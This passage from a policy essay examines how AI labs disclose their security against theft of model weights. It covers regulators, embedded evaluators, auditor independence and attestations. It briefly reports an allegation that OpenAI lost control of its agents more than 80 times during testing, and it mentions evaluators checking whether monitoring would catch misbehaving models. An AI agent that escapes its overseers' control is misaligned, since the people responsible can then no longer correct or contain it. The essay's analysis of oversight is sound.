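Each fact the lab publishes makes the gang five times more likely to have all of them, but the first adds less than one percentage point to that chance and the last adds 80. The lab can keep the chance at 20 per cent or lower by withholding a single fact. If the gang has only a 1 per cent chance of finding that fact, its chance of having them all cannot exceed 1 per cent, whatever else the lab publishes. The objection therefore gives a lab good reason to identify and protect the facts that are hardest to discover, rather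 than withhold everything. A cautious lab would protect more than one, in case an employee leaks the first.

Some facts, such as the number of failed attempts by outside testers, do not help a gang find the weights, however many other documents it reads. Someone who raises the mosaic objection should therefore have to explain, at least to a trusted outsider, what the combined facts would reveal and what the disputed fact adds. This requirement would not catch every danger, because nobody can foresee all the ways future models will combine facts. A lab can reduce that risk by publishing test results, such as how far testers got, instead of security features, such as which products stopped them.

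### Secrecy that protects a reputation

A lab may also keep quiet because the truth would embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether a lab wants to avoid embarrassment, avoid helping attackers, or both. The lab's stated reason is some evidence of its motive. For example, none of the reasons reported for OpenAI's silence about the 2023 intrusion was that disclosure would have helped attackers.

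Once a lab has repaired a fault, security is usually a weak reason to hide that the fault existed, but the fault may be as embarrassing as before. A lab that cares only about attackers should therefore disclose the fault after repairing it, while one that cares about its reputation may never do so. Outsiders can also judge a lab's motives by comparing how it treats good and bad news of the same kind. If a lab announces that it has passed one audit but calls the findings of a less flattering one too sensitive even to summarise, it is probably not concerned mainly about attackers.

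By these tests, Anthropic's record is fairly good, though mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a failure the company disclosed in its own Risk Report of August 2026. That disclosure strongly suggests that Anthropic does not always put its reputation first. But the failure concerned misuse of the models rather than theft of the weights, and Anthropic has been less forthcoming about how often testers have reached its weights.

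Accepting security as an excuse for any silence mostly benefits labs with poor defences. Suppose half of all labs have good security and the other half never publish test results. If 90 per cent of the good labs publish theirs, a silent lab has only a 9 per cent chance of being good (0.05 / 0.55), so investors and policymakers can infer that its security is probably poor. If the good labs accept that results are too dangerous to publish, and only 20 per cent still publish, a silent lab has a 44 per cent chance of being good (0.4 / 0.9). That is close to the 50 per cent chance for any lab, so investors and policymakers learn almost nothing from its silence, and the good labs get little credit for their work.

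Nobody seems to have shown whether admitting weakness attracts attackers to a lab, or whether claiming strength deters them. A lab that says it keeps its test results secret to avoid attracting attackers may be sincere. The best evidence of its motive is whether it shows the results to people who could keep them from attackers. If it refuses, it is probably worried about what those people would think.

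## Telling regulators and auditors but not the public

A lab that worries about criminal gangs can still show its network plans to a regulator or an auditor. This is *selective disclosure*, telling some audiences what the lab withholds from the rest. If it worked, policymakers could judge a lab's security and attackers would learn nothing new. California, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted some version of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed agreements with outside evaluators on terms of their own.

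### California, the European Union and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

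Readers of the framework therefore learn that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is, and they can compare how much each lab removes. Under the redaction rule, the lab keeps the full text and doesn't have to send it to anyone, but the state's Attorney General could presumably demand it during an investigation. Martinez (2025) points out that the permission to redact covers only published documents, and therefore worries about developers' trade secrets. This limit helps regulators, because a lab can't use the permission to black out what it files confidentially.

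The confidential filings contain fairly little information. Normally every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The summaries mainly cover what the models might do inside the company rather than who might steal the models.

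Theft mostly falls outside the reporting duty. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a lab's best model, and the lab would not have to tell California under this provision until someone was hurt. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI would not have qualified either. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a lab follows its framework. An earlier version, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have required independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

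The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, gives the regulator much more information. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies to protect the riskiest models adequately against cyberattack, and following the Code is one way to show that they do. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It gives the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to its safety and security framework and to a report on each model. The public gets summaries where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company may remove anything that would weaken its defences or expose commercial secrets. The company must report a serious breach involving a model's weights to the AI Office within five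 days, whether or not anyone is injured.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026, and that month it requested information on security practices. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for false answers to such a request. The answers go to officials who must by law protect trade secrets, so the public will learn little from them unless the Commission publishes its conclusions.

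Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise and follow accepted auditing standards. State agencies also receive regular risk summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

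The law leaves each developer to write its own framework, so an auditor may largely be checking whether the lab did what it promised, rather than how strong its security is. A lab that promised only to stop amateurs could presumably pass. An auditor would still catch a lab that promised SL3 and delivered SL2, which nobody outside the lab can do now.

The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour. The EU's 3 per cent fine would cost the same company $900 million.

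### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. Each company has since decided these matters for itself.

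Anthropic moved first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead give that information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six people from METR now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed.

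These terms are less restrictive than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic still gives other evaluators less freedom. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit Transluce, describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, it will report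 which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen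 access, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

On the question of theft, what assessors study matters more than how much access they have. OpenAI's assessors will study whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would notice if they did not. None of the four has announced that it will test whether a thief could reach the weights. METR's remit at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and practices, which is broad enough to include theft, but METR specialises in evaluating models rather than breaking into networks. So the most open arrangements so far were not designed to show how well labs are protected against theft.

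| Arrangement | Who sees unpublished information | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The lab keeps the full framework. A state office gets risk summaries and some incident reports. | The framework, with redactions described and justified |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Summaries, where necessary, with sensitive parts removed |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An auditor from 2028. State agencies get risk summaries and incident reports. | The framework, and audit results as far as the law requires |
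| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators | METR's findings, with redactions it may dispute |
| OpenAI's pilots | Assessors whose access OpenAI sets, and for Transluce's full report a board committee | Reports with redactions, and in Transluce's case nothing on internal-only models |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Whatever the company and the auditor agree |

### A regulator's files as a target

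Telling regulators or auditors a secret creates new copies of it, or at least more people who know it. On 23 January 2024, intruders entered the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), the online system through which American chemical plants gave the government their security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, ran the system. The intruders got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had issued an emergency order to other agencies about flaws in such devices. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruders took anything, but it could not rule out that they had seen some of the files. It warned the plants in June.

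A regulator that held every lab's security plans would be an even more attractive target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs and a regulator holding copies of all their plans each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being robbed of them by an intelligence service. Sharing plans with the regulator raises the chance that the service gets a given lab's plans from 10 to 19 per cent, and the chance that it gets all five sets from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10.

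A regulator can best protect a lab's files by not collecting them. An inspector can read a plan at the lab, on the lab's machines, and leave with only their conclusions. Anthropic's evaluators use company hardware, Transluce's will work on devices that OpenAI provides, and California leaves the unredacted framework with the company. The AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A regulator that works this way would hold little worth stealing. A foreign intelligence service could still try to recruit its inspectors, but a handful of inspectors adds little to the number of employees who already know what is in the files.

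The drawback is that the lab controls what the inspector sees. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI's spokesman said it had been open about the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI gave California less under subpoena than Anthropic gave METR voluntarily.

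The same complaint also made one of OpenAI's private answers public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number helps the public judge how well the company contains its models and is of no use to a thief.

### Auditors who depend on the lab

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's own criteria similarly require that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend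 on it financially or operationally.

The best evidence on how much auditors' independence matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The study can't separate the effects of the payment, the assignment and the repeat measurements. A state could copy all three for AI labs fairly easily, except that few firms have the skill to test a lab's security by imitating a criminal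 syndicate, let alone an intelligence service.

Outside evaluators can depend on a lab for information as well as money. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators learn less if employees fear being fired for talking to them, and they may never find out what the employees withheld.

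Evaluators can also run out of time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Anthropic had itself made the comparison with bank examiners, though it admitted the parallel was imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

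Krell's point is weaker for a test of theft than for a review of everything a lab does. Six people can't read all of a lab's documents, but six good attackers can show that the weights can be stolen if they manage to reach them. Their failure would prove little, because so few people had tried.

There is a reasonable case for letting labs choose their evaluators for now, but it supports only letting a lab reject a particular person on security grounds, not letting it decide which questions the evaluator may ask. No law yet forces labs to admit anyone, and a lab is more likely to open its systems to people it trusts. An unsuitable evaluator could also leak information. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR partly because evaluators may work for other companies too.

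### Why investors can't have a private briefing

A publicly traded lab has less freedom to brief investors privately than to brief regulators. Under Regulation FD, a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, a listed American company that intentionally gives important unpublished information to selected shareholders or investment professionals must make it public at the same time. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, but they could then be prosecuted for insider trading if they traded on it. An investor told in confidence that testers had stolen a lab's weights could therefore do little with the information.

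The rule is useful because it stops a company from warning a favoured fund to sell before bad news comes out, leaving investors it had not warned to buy the shares. It still allows selective disclosure to officials, or to an auditor bound to confidentiality, but investors as a group can learn little more than the public does. Anthropic could have briefed a large investor privately before its shares were listed, but now it has to disclose publicly anything it wants the market to know.

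### A verdict without the evidence

The public and investors therefore receive a conclusion they can't check. They accept this in banking, where customers rely on an examiner having read a file that few of them could read. But a bank examiner works for the state and the bank can't make the examiner leave, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

How much a favourable verdict should reassure anyone depends on how often the auditor passes insecure labs. Suppose that half of all labs are secure against gangs, and that any auditor passes 90 per cent of those. Suppose also that an independent auditor passes 20 per cent of the insecure labs, while one who depends on the lab passes 70 per cent.

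| Auditor | Chance that a lab that passes is secure | Chance that a lab that fails is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 89% |
| Dependent on the lab | 56% | 75% |

With these invented numbers, a pass from the dependent auditor barely raises a reader's confidence above the initial 50 per cent. A failure is still informative, because such an auditor rarely reports one without good cause. So readers should take a dependent auditor's criticism seriously even when they discount its praise.

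Evaluators can help readers by publishing the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's consent to it as an essential part of the deal. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused three requests for access still can't see what was withheld, but knows to trust the evaluators' conclusion less. A lab that expects its refusals to become public also has a reason to refuse less often.

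### What a public attestation must contain

The lab's full test report can go to a regulator or, as Transluce's will, to a board committee. The public needs a short *attestation*, in which the tester states over its signature what it tested and found. Accounting firms already produce similar reports of both kinds. A SOC 2 report describes a company's controls and the auditor's tests of them for a restricted group of readers, usually under a confidentiality agreement, while a SOC 3 report gives anyone the auditor's opinion. Both certify that the controls met certain criteria, but they don't certify that an attacker of a given strength failed.

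Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method that is better suited to attacks. The developer states a safety claim, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it and publish the result. Apollo had misaligned models in mind, but a lab could also claim that it stops OC3 attacks and let testers try to prove it wrong. The attestation would need six things to be useful to someone who can't see the evidence.

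| Item | What it should state | How readers could be misled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker level | The testers' budget, time and starting access, and the nearest RAND class | They might take a defence against amateurs for a defence against states. |
| Scope | Which models, networks and buildings the test covered | They might think the weights were safe when the testers tried only the office network. |
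| Tester | Who did the work, who chose and paid them, and what access the lab refused | They might trust a dependent auditor too much. |
| Date | When the test took place, and any major change since | They might rely on a result from before the lab doubled its staff. |
| Result | How many attempts there were, how far each got, and how many the lab noticed | They might read "passed" as "nobody got near the weights". |
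| Exclusions | Which attackers, insiders and suppliers the test left out | They might assume that the result covered everyone. |

A complete attestation could fit into a paragraph:

> In February 2027, eight testers made six attempts to copy the weights of our client's unreleased models. A state agency chose us and paid us from a common fund. We spent $1 million in all. We began three of the attempts with an ordinary employee's login. In one attempt we reached a machine that held weights but did not remove them. The lab noticed four of the six attempts. It has since repaired the faults we used, and we confirmed the repairs. We did not test cloud companies' data centres, staff with standing access to the weights, or the methods of state intelligence services.

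A legislator can tell from this result that the lab did fairly well against something like a criminal syndicate, that it missed a third of the attempts, and that nobody has tested it against a state. An investor can compare the result with next year's. A gang learns that stealing the weights is hard but not impossible, but not where the machines are or how the testers reached one.

The list of exclusions is the part most likely to help an attacker, since it might lead him to try the cloud companies. But the testers' not having tried that route doesn't mean it is open, and it may be secure. If the lab knows that an excluded part is weak, the full report to the regulator should include the weakness, and the public version can describe the exclusion more broadly until the lab has fixed it.

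Anthropic lists the attackers its security does and doesn't cover, and Google DeepMind gives a RAND level, but neither statement includes the most important details, which are who tested the security, when, and with what result. Readers therefore have to take each company's word on whether it reached its target. The Illinois audits could supply these details from 2028 if auditors include a real attempt at theft in their assessment of a lab's controls. The law's requirement to follow "best practices" allows this, but auditors of AI labs haven't yet agreed on what those practices are.
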